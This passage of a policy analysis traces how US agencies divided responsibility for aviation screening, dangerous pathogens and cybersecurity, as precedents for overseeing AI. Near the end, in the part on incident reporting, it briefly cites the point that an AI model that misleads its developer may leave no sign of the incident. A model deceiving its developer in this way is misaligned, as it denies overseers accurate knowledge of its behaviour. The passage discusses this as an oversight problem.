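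The Homeland Security Secretary, whose department includes TSA, can legally stop any of the inspector general's audits as well as restrict a report. Duckworth (2026) objected in February that Noem's office kept reminding the inspector general of this power, which no Secretary had ever used. Using it could end the inspector general's tests, which are the main independent check on TSA.

### Did the transfer improve security?

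The strongest argument for the transfer is that it made one agency responsible for screening. Before 2001 the FAA wrote the rules, the airlines were liable for breaking them, and minimum-wage contractors did the work. Each could blame the others. TSA hires, trains and tests the screeners under one national standard, and Congress knows which agency to question when they fail. In 2015 this arrangement worked reasonably well. DHS OIG (2015) told Congress that Secretary Jeh Johnson had summoned TSA's senior leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary test results. TSA then opened a training academy and changed its procedures. The FAA's Red Team had reported high failure rates for a decade without prompting a similar response.

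But putting one agency in charge did not make it clear who inside the agency should fix a problem. In a 2019 review of TSA's own covert testing, GAO found that TSA officials sometimes took up to seven months to assign an office to start work on a weakness, and had no deadlines for doing so. The shoe dispute also shows that clear responsibility is of little use if the responsible agency cannot discuss the evidence.

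Evidence from other countries offers some support for the transfer. In the five countries GAO visited before the attacks, the government or the airport was responsible for screening, and turnover was about 50 percent a year or less. In joint tests with the FAA, screeners in one of those countries found objects at more than twice the rate of American screeners. Most of the five also paid screeners better and trained them for longer, so GAO could not tell which difference mattered. Better pay and training might have achieved much of the improvement without a new agency.

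The test results don't show whether federal screeners did better or worse than the private screeners they replaced. Screeners missed 20 percent of test objects in 1987 and about 96 percent in 2015, but the 2015 tests were harder. Inspectors in 1987 used standard objects and made them fairly easy to find, while the 2015 testers were trying to get through. GAO had observed before the federal takeover that detection fell as tests became more realistic. The Red Team's Frankfurt figures were worse than TSA's in 2015, though they came from checked baggage abroad. A fair comparison would need the same test before and after 2001, and nobody has published one.

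Critics also accuse the security system of preparing for the last attack, and there is much truth in this. From the late 1980s officials concentrated on finding explosives, but the 2001 hijackers did not need any. Congress then turned to cockpit doors and armed air marshals. A month after the act became law, Richard Reid tried to set off a bomb hidden in his shoes on a flight to Miami, and passengers had to take off their shoes for years afterward. Yet the shoe rule was apparently still covering a real gap when Noem dropped it. Duckworth's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of TSA's body scanners "can't scan shoes".

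The lack of evidence about the benefits is harder to defend. The 2001 act requires TSA to consider whether a regulation's costs are excessive for the security it adds. However, the head of TSA can waive the estimate of lives saved when one is not feasible, and can issue urgent rules without public comment or the cost-benefit analysis that presidents normally require. These exemptions are understandable, because terrorist attacks on aircraft are too rare for reliable statistics. Covert tests measure how often a planted weapon gets through, but not how many attackers the prospect of a search deterred. The absence of another attack like September 11 proves little about checkpoints, because stronger cockpit doors, better intelligence and passengers' willingness to fight back all changed at about the same time.

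### Why safety stayed more open

Air safety depends on people admitting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to confidentially report errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it so that the FAA does not receive the names. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the reports in a database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

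When an accident happens, the NTSB investigates and publishes its findings, the evidence behind them and a probable cause. It does not decide who is legally liable. The FAA can reject the board's recommendations, but it has to answer them, and everyone can read the exchange. The safety system generally publishes what went wrong without revealing who made the mistake, and some other information also stays secret. The board does not release cockpit voice recordings, and airlines share some safety data only because the law protects it from disclosure.

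Aviation security officials often hide what went wrong, and screeners and airlines have had more to fear from reporting failures than people working in aviation safety. Before 2001, the FAA could fine an airline whenever its screeners missed a standard test object. Security was therefore already less open than safety when the FAA oversaw both, so the move to TSA cannot be the only cause. Much of the difference exists because publishing how a tester hid a bomb could help a terrorist do the same, while publishing how a wing cracked carries no such risk.

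That reasoning applies better to methods and specific weaknesses than to overall results. In 1998 and 1999 the Transportation Department's inspector general tested access to secure areas at eight major airports. The testers got in 68 percent of the time and boarded aircraft 117 times. The inspector general published the results in November 1999, and GAO later repeated them in open testimony. In new tests between December 1999 and March 2000, testers still got in more than 30 percent of the time, a large improvement within months. Publication may not have caused the improvement, since airports also knew by then that they were being tested. Auditors still publish some failures of this kind. In November 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reported an audit of about 20 airports where TSA had not enforced its own vetting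 rules. Some workers had kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them.

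## What happened to dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters?

While Congress was debating aviation security in the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Congress tightened control over dangerous pathogens but left the health and agriculture departments in charge of regulating them. The FBI became responsible for checking people who wanted access. Several related programs moved to the new Department of Homeland Security, and some of them later moved back.

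### The attacks

Anthrax is a disease people catch from spores of the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 cases and five deaths from the letters. The letters investigators recovered were postmarked September 18 and October 9, 2001, and addressed to NBC News, the New York Post and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. A Washington mail center where two of the dead had worked stayed closed for more than two years.

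Health officials began the investigation, and the FBI took over once the letters pointed to a crime. The two groups wanted test results for different purposes. According to GAO, local health officials complained that FBI agents insisted on informing their own managers first, which delayed getting the results to the doctors treating patients.

### What the old rules covered

In 1995 a microbiologist named Larry Wayne Harris obtained three vials of plague bacteria by lying about why he wanted them. A court convicted him of mail and wire fraud. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's history (2023), laboratories at the time did not have to register with the government or report such transfers.

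Congress responded in 1996 by telling the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, listed 42 of these "select agents". From April 1997, a laboratory that wanted to send or receive one had to register and show that it had suitable safety equipment and a legitimate research need. A laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to tell anyone unless it wanted to transfer it.

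GAO reviewed the program after the anthrax letters and found it weak even within its limited scope. CDC aimed to inspect each registered laboratory once every three years, but no rule required it to. The program had nine staff in fiscal 2001. GAO found problems with how CDC approved laboratories, tracked shipments and maintained its databases. The law did not cover possession, so the government had no complete list of laboratories that held anthrax, which would have helped investigators in October 2001.

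### Registration, inspection and FBI checks

Congress first restricted possession, in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. *Module 1.0*, a teaching guide from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the Act allowed people to have select agents only for genuine research and similar purposes. It also barred "restricted persons" from access, including people with certain criminal records and nonresident citizens of designated countries.

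The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act followed in June 2002. It required every laboratory that possessed a select agent to register, even if it didn't plan to ship any. It also gave the Agriculture Department similar powers over diseases of animals and plants, which CDC's program had not covered. Officials planned to mail a form to about 190,000 facilities to find out which select agents each one had, according to *Required Notification of Possession/Non-Possession of Select Agents Deadline*, a notice from BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. By the end of 2003, 521 institutions had registered.

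An institution applies to CDC or to the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, depending on whether the agent threatens people, animals or plants. Some agents threaten more than one, and the two agencies oversee those together. The institution names an official responsible for following the rules. The FBI then checks whether the institution and each person who would have access are restricted persons or have suspected links to terrorism. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and the agencies approve or refuse the registration. Once registered, the institution needs approval for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release.

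Few people fail the checks. In 2021 the program had 8,367 approved individuals and denied access to 22. The work also moved into fewer places between the end of 2003 and the end of 2022. The number of registered institutions fell from 521 to 234, while the number of approved people rose from about 7,600 to about 8,500.

The 2002 act also protected some of the registration information from disclosure, as CDC noted that December. This secrecy is easier to justify than hiding the overall failure rate at airport checkpoints, because a thief could use a list of buildings that contain anthrax and plague.

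### Why health officials kept the program

Within a week of the June 2002 act, the White House proposed moving the select agent program from HHS to a new Department of Homeland Security. Its bill would also have given the department control over research on biological threats and over grants that helped states prepare for an attack.

GAO supported moving the select agent program, because the program's main purpose was to keep pathogens away from terrorists. It was more worried about moving the grants and the research. When an unusual disease appears, nobody knows at first whether it is natural, and officials briefly feared that the West Nile virus outbreak in New York was an attack. The same laboratories and disease investigators have to respond either way. A security department that set their priorities might neglect ordinary outbreaks, much as the Coast Guard later spent less time on fisheries.

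Microbiologists and public health groups lobbied against the move. The House Energy and Commerce Committee recommended leaving the health programs with HHS, and the special committee writing the homeland security bill agreed, according to *House backs keeping HHS in charge of bioterrorism preparedness* (2002) from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research center. The final law also left the select agent program with HHS but required HHS to work with Homeland Security on the list of agents and on security measures, according to CIDRAP's *Homeland Security law leaves HHS in control of bioterrorism preparedness* (2002).

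Congress left the select agent program with HHS, although its own auditors had favored moving it to the new Department of Homeland Security. Unlike the immigration service, CDC had organized professionals to speak for it, a congressional committee that wanted to keep its jurisdiction, and a weeks-old law that gave HHS more power.

### The programs that moved

| Program | Under the 2002 homeland security law | Later |
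|---|---|---|
| National stockpile of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment | From HHS to Homeland Security | Back to HHS in 2004 |
| National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to emergencies | From HHS to Homeland Security | Back to HHS in 2007 |
| Plum Island, a laboratory for foreign animal diseases | From Agriculture to Homeland Security | Homeland Security built a replacement in Kansas, which Agriculture took over |
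| Select agent program | Stayed with HHS and Agriculture | No change |

The stockpile spent less than a year and a half at Homeland Security. CDC had run it before the attacks, and Stephen Prior of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies wrote that it had not yet faced a real emergency at that time. The 2002 law made Homeland Security responsible for setting the stockpile's goals and managing its assets, but the doctors and scientists who knew which drugs to buy and how quickly the drugs would spoil were still at HHS. A lobbyist for the microbiologists told CIDRAP that she wasn't sure why Congress had moved the stockpile. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 returned management of the stockpile to HHS, according to a White House review of the program.

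Project BioShield was meant to encourage companies to develop products such as anthrax vaccines, which few will do when the only likely customer is the government and it may never place an order. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for purchases over ten years. It put the money in Homeland Security's budget, and that department decided which threats were serious enough to justify a purchase, while HHS chose the products and signed the contracts. Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* reports that HHS committed about $3.3 billion. Later Congresses cancelled or redirected most of the rest, more than a third of the original sum.

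The guarantee was not enough for small companies. The largest early contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine, with nearly all payment due on delivery. VaxGen ran into trouble during testing, and HHS ended the contract in December 2006. That same month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), also in HHS, which pays companies to carry a product from basic research to the point where the government can buy it. A chart by HHS (2015) shows the sequence inside one department, from basic research through BARDA and BioShield purchases to the stockpile.

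Homeland Security got a research role mostly by building a new center. The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies how dangerous particular biological agents would be in an attack and analyzes samples for criminal investigations. Building it was easier than taking a laboratory from HHS because money was plentiful. Federal biodefense spending rose from $294 million in 2001, all of it at HHS, to $5.2 billion in 2004 for the two departments together (HHS, 2004).

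### What the rules cost researchers

Many scientists expected the new rules to drive people out of the field. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in a 2010 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They counted published papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the laws, tracked who wrote them and with whom, and compared the output with research funding. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

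The select agent field grew after 2002. More researchers published more papers, newcomers arrived faster, and more institutions worked together. But authors also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen among the *Klebsiella* researchers. The clearest loss was that each research dollar produced fewer papers.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
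|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

These output figures appear in *Pathogen Security*, a later review of the rules. CMU Portugal's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, described a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. That range overstates the effect of regulation, because *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a cost increase by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

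Even those numbers are probably too high, because funding for select agents jumped when the rules arrived, and much of the new money went into buildings, equipment and training, which produce no papers for years. Funding for *Klebsiella* did not jump in the same way, so the comparison cannot separate the cost of paperwork and guards from the cost of expanding a field quickly. The study does show that a regulated field can expand if the government pays enough, and that counting papers alone would have hidden the extra expense.

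### A suspect with permission

The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax came from the government's own biodefense program. All the letters contained the Ames strain, which the Army had kept since 1981 and shared with other laboratories. At first the FBI looked into Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher who became widely known as a "person of interest" in 2002. By 2007 genetic tests had led investigators to a flask labeled RMR-1029 at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the Army kept it. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, had prepared and looked after the flask.

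Investigators then examined everyone who could have reached the flask and ruled out everyone but Ivins. Their case against him also rested on his unexplained hours in the laboratory before each mailing, his emails and his behavior during the investigation. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he killed himself in July 2008, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI asked the National Academies to examine the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. It found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask RMR-1029 as a source, but said the evidence did not prove it. When scientists grew the letter material in dishes, a few colonies looked unusual because they carried rare mutations. The FBI searched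 for four of these mutations in samples from laboratories around the world and found them in RMR-1029. But the same mutations might have appeared independently in another culture, and investigators had not explored that possibility rigorously.

The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the attacker needed. Preparing the spores could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The committee did not review the rest of the criminal case and took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. Its doubts therefore weaken one important part of the case but do not implicate anyone else.

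If the Justice Department was right that Ivins sent the letters, the 2002 rules would have done little to stop him. The Army could legally hold anthrax, and Ivins had worked with it for years. The FBI check mainly looks for things like a criminal record, a designated nationality or a terrorist connection, and Ivins kept working with anthrax after the checks began.

Keeping an inventory wouldn't have helped much either. The National Research Council noted that if the powder did come from RMR-1029, someone must have used material from the flask to grow a new batch. Because bacteria multiply, a thief would need only a trace, and the flask would look as full as before. While Congress was still considering the rules, one expert told MLO, a trade magazine for medical laboratories, that it would be easy to remove a culture no matter how the government regulated select agents (*Congress considers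 greater federal oversight of labs handling select agents*).

A closer look at Ivins might have worked better. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records after his death and reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it. In 2012, eleven years after the letters, the program began requiring institutions to assess the suitability of people who work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, and to keep monitoring them for problems. That rule addresses the risk from a trusted insider much more directly than a criminal records check does.

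The original rules were still useful. They closed the gap that Harris had used and helped investigators know where to look after an attack. Congress wanted the national database to describe strains in enough detail to help trace one back to its source. If the Justice Department was wrong about Ivins, controls on who could obtain the Ames strain may also have been more relevant than they seem.

### Accidents in approved laboratories

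Several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014 and 2015 also tested the system. In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals, did not properly confirm that they were dead, and sent them to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live ones. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, but none became ill. CDC's leaders then learned that, months earlier, another of its laboratories had accidentally mixed a deadly bird flu virus into a milder one and shipped it to an Agriculture Department laboratory.

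In July 2014 government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some of the virus was still alive. In May 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax for about a decade. Its staff had treated the spores with radiation and believed they were dead. The shipments went to nearly 200 laboratories in all fifty states and nine other countries.

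Anthrax, smallpox and the bird flu virus were all on the select agent list. CDC and Dugway were part of the program, and their staff had permission to handle the agents. The Defense Department also had its own, stricter rules for select agents, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes. The incidents resulted from faulty laboratory technique and a failure to check the results. The smallpox vials exposed a different weakness, which is that registration doesn't cover agents an institution has forgotten it has.

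The program had safety requirements, and its inspectors looked for violations. But until 2017 its rules had no detailed requirements for proving that a method of killing an agent worked. The 2001 and 2002 laws had concentrated on who could obtain a pathogen, and officials spent their first years building a system to determine that.

The program's own figures are better than these accidents suggest. Its 2023 history lists almost 3,600 reports of releases over twenty years. Only three led to illness, and none led to spread outside a laboratory. That is good evidence that containment and medical care usually work. The history also records no confirmed thefts from a registered institution, but this is weaker evidence, because someone could take a trace and grow more without the institution noticing anything missing.

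### Oversight in 2026

CDC and the Agriculture Department still run the select agent program, which had 230 registered institutions in 2024. Advances in biology have made its list less complete. The list covers genetic material that can produce an infectious virus but leaves out shorter dangerous sequences, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an April 2026 law paper.

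The newest restrictions limit federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal support for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), approved in July, turns the suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with a test of what the research could lead to. An experiment can fall under the ban if, for example, it could make an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species, and the consequences for society could be serious.

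Scientists must state in writing whether their work might qualify, and a single government-wide review body will examine the uncertain cases. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no problem. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report banned research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The Director of National Intelligence and three Cabinet departments must also list foreign institutions that are barred from federally funded work.

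No single agency is in charge of this research. Each funding agency enforces the policy on its own grants, and the White House science and budget offices can audit the records. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed rules, and the 2025 suspension remains in force until those rules and the new review system are ready. The policy strongly encourages companies that take no federal money to follow similar procedures but does not require them to. It also largely excludes purely computational work, though the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of biology and AI.

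Microbiologists object that the ban is too broad. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead invest in safer facilities and training. A separate proposal, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), is closer to that idea. It would extend NIH's laboratory safety rules, which now cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, to all biohazards. Institutions would have to report every incident, including potential exposures, in the two highest-security types of laboratory, according to an NIH summary (2026). Public comment closed on October 19. The rules would apply only to institutions that NIH supports, so they would not cover an Army laboratory that takes no NIH money.

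## Why has cybersecurity never had a single owner?

The closest precedent for today's dispute over who should judge AI models is a 1980s argument about who should protect the government's computers. The candidates were the NSA and the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, now called NIST. In 1987 Congress chose the laboratory for civilian systems and left classified ones to the NSA, and that split still stands. The government set up several more cyber offices in response to later attacks, but none took charge of all cybersecurity.

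### The NSA's first claim

In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenage hacker, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like it could really happen. Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), which retells a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, traces the first White House directive on hacking to that question. The NSA wanted a directive for its own reasons. Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, removing the standards laboratory from computer security work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a critic of the NSA, obtained the memo and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

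Reagan signed the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, in September 1984. It made the NSA director "National Manager", with power to approve all standards, techniques and equipment for securing government computers and communications. The Commerce Department could still publish computer security standards written by its National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), but only if a Cabinet-level steering group approved them. The directive also covered unclassified information if losing it could harm national security. Defense and intelligence agencies held 12 of the 22 votes on the committee that wrote the detailed policies.

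The civilian agencies did need help. GAO surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 of them and found all 25 vulnerable to abuse, fraud or error. Only two systems had adequate employee training. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step.

### Why Congress reversed it

Support fell away once officials defined "sensitive" information. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that extended the category to economic, financial, agricultural and other information touching any federal interest. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, told Congress that nobody would spend money on data that fell outside this definition. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records other objections. Mead Data Central,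 which sold access to the Nexis database of news and public documents, feared restrictions on material already available in print. Representative Jack Brooks, who had written the law on government computer purchases, said that the "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything."

Banks had a separate complaint about the NSA, which had announced that it would not recertify the Data Encryption Standard after 1988. The Bureau of Standards had issued the standard in the 1970s, and banks used it to protect electronic transfers. A BankAmerica manager testified that the NSA's decision had slowed the development of encryption for finance. Members of Congress also disliked how the White House had acted. Representative Dan Glickman pointed out that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by labeling a regulation a national security directive.

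GAO had changed its position by then. In *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, Socolar (1987) testified for GAO that the military would gain a "worrisome" degree of control over civilian information.

The NSA's director, Lieutenant General William Odom, replied that giving the work to the bureau would mean building the same program twice, once for civilian agencies and once for the military. This was a serious argument, and Kammer admitted that the NSA had technical skills his bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. He also said that the two agencies had worked well together under the directive. The case against the NSA therefore rested more on what it could do with such broad authority than on what it had done to civilian agencies since 1984.

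No disaster forced the change. A first bill had failed in the previous Congress, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987 while negotiating over the second. The House passed that bill in June, and Reagan signed it as the Computer Security Act in January 1988. Opponents of the directive had won by shifting the debate from protecting computers to who controls information. The act gave the bureau the final say on standards for sensitive but unclassified federal systems and required it to draw on the NSA's guidelines only where it judged them suitable. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) quoted an information industry lobbyist who called the law "a tremendous step forward".

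### What the two agencies then agreed

The law gave the bureau responsibility without giving it the expertise. Socolar had warned that the bureau would need far more capability to do the job. Instead of building that capability, it signed an agreement with the NSA in March 1989. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989), Kammer, by then acting director of the renamed NIST, signed for the bureau, and Vice Admiral William Studeman signed for the NSA. The two agencies set up a working group, with three members from each, to review new security techniques before they became public and check that they were consistent with national security.

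EPIC describes the agreement as an attempt to return to the NSA what Congress had taken away. Socolar (1989) was more careful, telling Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that the agreement did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce but would probably define how the agencies worked together. A July 1990 presidential directive then confirmed the NSA director as National Manager for national security systems.

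The effects showed in the standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent an electronic document and whether anyone has altered it. NIST first asked for methods in 1982 but did not approve a standard until May 1994. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the delay to national security concerns and, later, patent problems. The method NIST chose could sign messages but not encrypt them. A companion standard, used in the "Clipper chip" for telephones, could encrypt calls, but the government kept a way for legally authorized investigators to listen.

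OTA concluded that both standards were part of a long-term strategy to slow the spread of hard-to-break encryption inside the United States. The government wanted people to protect their information, but it also wanted to keep reading foreign messages and tapping criminals' phones. NIST published the standards, but the NSA's interests shaped them. Meanwhile, federal agencies that needed digital signatures had begun looking at commercial products.

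### The standard with a hidden weakness

In 2006 NIST published four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was slower than the other three, so some cryptographers wondered why anyone wanted it.

In simplified form, the method uses two fixed public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number that changes at every step. The generator multiplies the secret number by Q to produce its output, and by P to produce the next secret number. Nobody can practically work backward from the output to the secret number. But whoever picked the points may know a number *d* for which P equals *d* times Q. They could then multiply the output by *d* to get the next secret number, and use that to compute every later output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper who knows *d* has to try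 about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and NIST kept the method. In September 2013 The New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness and pushed the standard through. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later withdrew the method. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

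Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept the secret number. Its director of research, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the method once outsiders showed the danger, and called its failure to do so regrettable. Whether or not the NSA kept the number, NIST suffered because it had published a method whose origins it could not vouch for. Outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST in 2014 told it to hire more cryptographers and feel free to reject the NSA's advice. Socolar had made a similar point about staff in 1987.

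The distrust spread abroad, and in 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two other NSA encryption methods after experts from several countries, including American allies, questioned the agency's motives. NIST recovered much of its standing by working in the open. To choose encryption that can withstand quantum computers, it ran a public competition in which researchers around the world spent years trying to break one another's entries, and it published the first resulting standards in 2024. But NIST cannot cut its ties with the NSA, because the U.S. Code requires the two to coordinate on guidelines for identifying national security systems, which are outside NIST's authority.

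### What later attacks moved

| Event | What followed | Did a different department take over? |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 infection of military networks | Cyber Command (2010) | No, the change was within Defense |
| 2015 theft of personnel records | A new home for background investigations (2019) | Yes, Defense |
| 2020 SolarWinds intrusions | National Cyber Director (2021) | No |
| 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown | Mandatory pipeline rules (2021) and an incident reporting law (2022) | No |

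In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to classified networks. The Pentagon took more than a year to remove it. At the time, one military organization defended the military's networks and another planned attacks on foreign ones. Defense Secretary Robert Gates merged them into Cyber Command and put the NSA's director in charge of it, since the NSA already had the experts and the equipment. This strengthened the NSA within the Defense Department but gave it no new authority over civilian networks.

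The theft from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, led to the one clear transfer of responsibility between agencies. Hackers whom American officials linked to China took background investigation records on 21.5 million people. The Obama administration first created a new investigations bureau inside the same office and asked the Defense Department to build the bureau's computer system. Congress then told the department to take back the investigations of its own personnel, which it had handed to the personnel office in 2005. Those investigations were most of the workload, and in 2019 President Trump moved the rest to the department.

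The Defense Department was the main customer and had the money, while the personnel office had few defenders and its director had resigned. But only the investigations moved, and Homeland Security remained responsible for protecting civilian agencies' networks. The transfer also did not quickly fix the technology. The replacement computer system, planned for 2019, was still unfinished years later.

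In November 2018 Congress turned the Department of Homeland Security's National Protection and Programs Directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which one proposal would now make the lead agency for AI. The new agency had a higher rank but kept most of the directorate's staff and duties.

Two years later, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. A private security firm, FireEye, discovered the operation while investigating a breach of its own network.

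Congress passed the defense bill creating the National Cyber Director before the SolarWinds attack became public, though the office is often described as a response to it. A congressional commission had proposed the office in March 2020, and both houses had passed the bill by December 11, two days before the news broke. At most, the attack made it easier for Congress to override Trump's veto of the bill, which he had issued for other reasons. The director advises the President and reviews agencies' cyber budgets but cannot give them orders, much like Tom Ridge in the first Office of Homeland Security.

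The SolarWinds hack led President Biden to order a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled loosely on the NTSB. The board had no power to demand evidence and no permanent investigators. Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were studying Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

The Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021 tested TSA, which had been responsible for the security of all forms of transportation, including pipelines, since 2001. Criminals encrypted the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down a pipeline that supplied almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers lined up at gas stations. TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, and GAO had found that the agency's pipeline branch shrank to a single full-time position in 2014. In 2018 two members of the federal energy regulator had suggested that Congress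 move pipeline security to another agency, perhaps the Energy Department.

Responsibility for pipeline cybersecurity stayed with TSA. Within three weeks of the attack, TSA used its emergency rulemaking power to order pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA. A second order that July required specific protections. TSA might have lost this responsibility if it had needed a new law before it could act.

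### A reporting law still without a rule

Before Colonial, most companies that suffered a cyberattack did not have to report it to the government. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Biden signed in March 2022, was supposed to change that. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns raised by SolarWinds and Colonial. The law will require companies in critical sectors to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours.

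Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco objected that the bill sent reports to CISA and left out the FBI, which would need the same information to chase the attackers. Congress kept CISA as the recipient but required it to pass reports to other agencies within 24 hours.

The duty takes effect only when CISA finishes a rule, which it had not done by late 2026. The rule it proposed in April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and a lapse in Homeland Security's funding delayed public meetings from the spring of 2026 to June. The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, most companies can choose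 whether to tell CISA about an incident, although federal civilian agencies and the pipeline companies under TSA's orders must report.

Much of the delay comes from the number of agencies already involved. A utility may have to report one incident to several of them, each with its own deadline and definition, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. Companies asked for a narrower rule that fits the existing ones. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that officials had given this "a lot of attention", according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But the White House has not released the draft, so companies can't tell how far CISA has gone to meet their request. CISA was also still trying to fill hundreds of important jobs in September, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling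 hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

OpenAI has proposed a federal law that uses the term "critical safety incident". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) compares this with cybersecurity, where four years have not been enough to settle which incidents companies must report. The victim of a cyberattack usually knows that something went wrong, but a model that misleads its developer may leave no such sign.

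### Who does what during an attack

The working division of labor dates from a directive President Obama issued in July 2016. The FBI leads the investigation, which includes collecting evidence, identifying the attackers and disrupting their operations. CISA helps the victim remove the intruders and warns others who may be at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence combines what the intelligence agencies know, including what the NSA has learned abroad. The Defense Department looks after its own networks. A private company that is attacked still controls its systems and can usually decline help.

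These jobs can conflict. An investigator may want to watch an intruder for a few days to learn who it is, while the people repairing the network want the intruder out immediately. Health officials and the FBI had a similar disagreement over test results during the anthrax investigation. Companies also have to decide whom to call. Colonial went to the FBI, and CISA's acting director told senators that his agency heard about the attack from the FBI, not the company.

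### Repairing flaws and exploiting them

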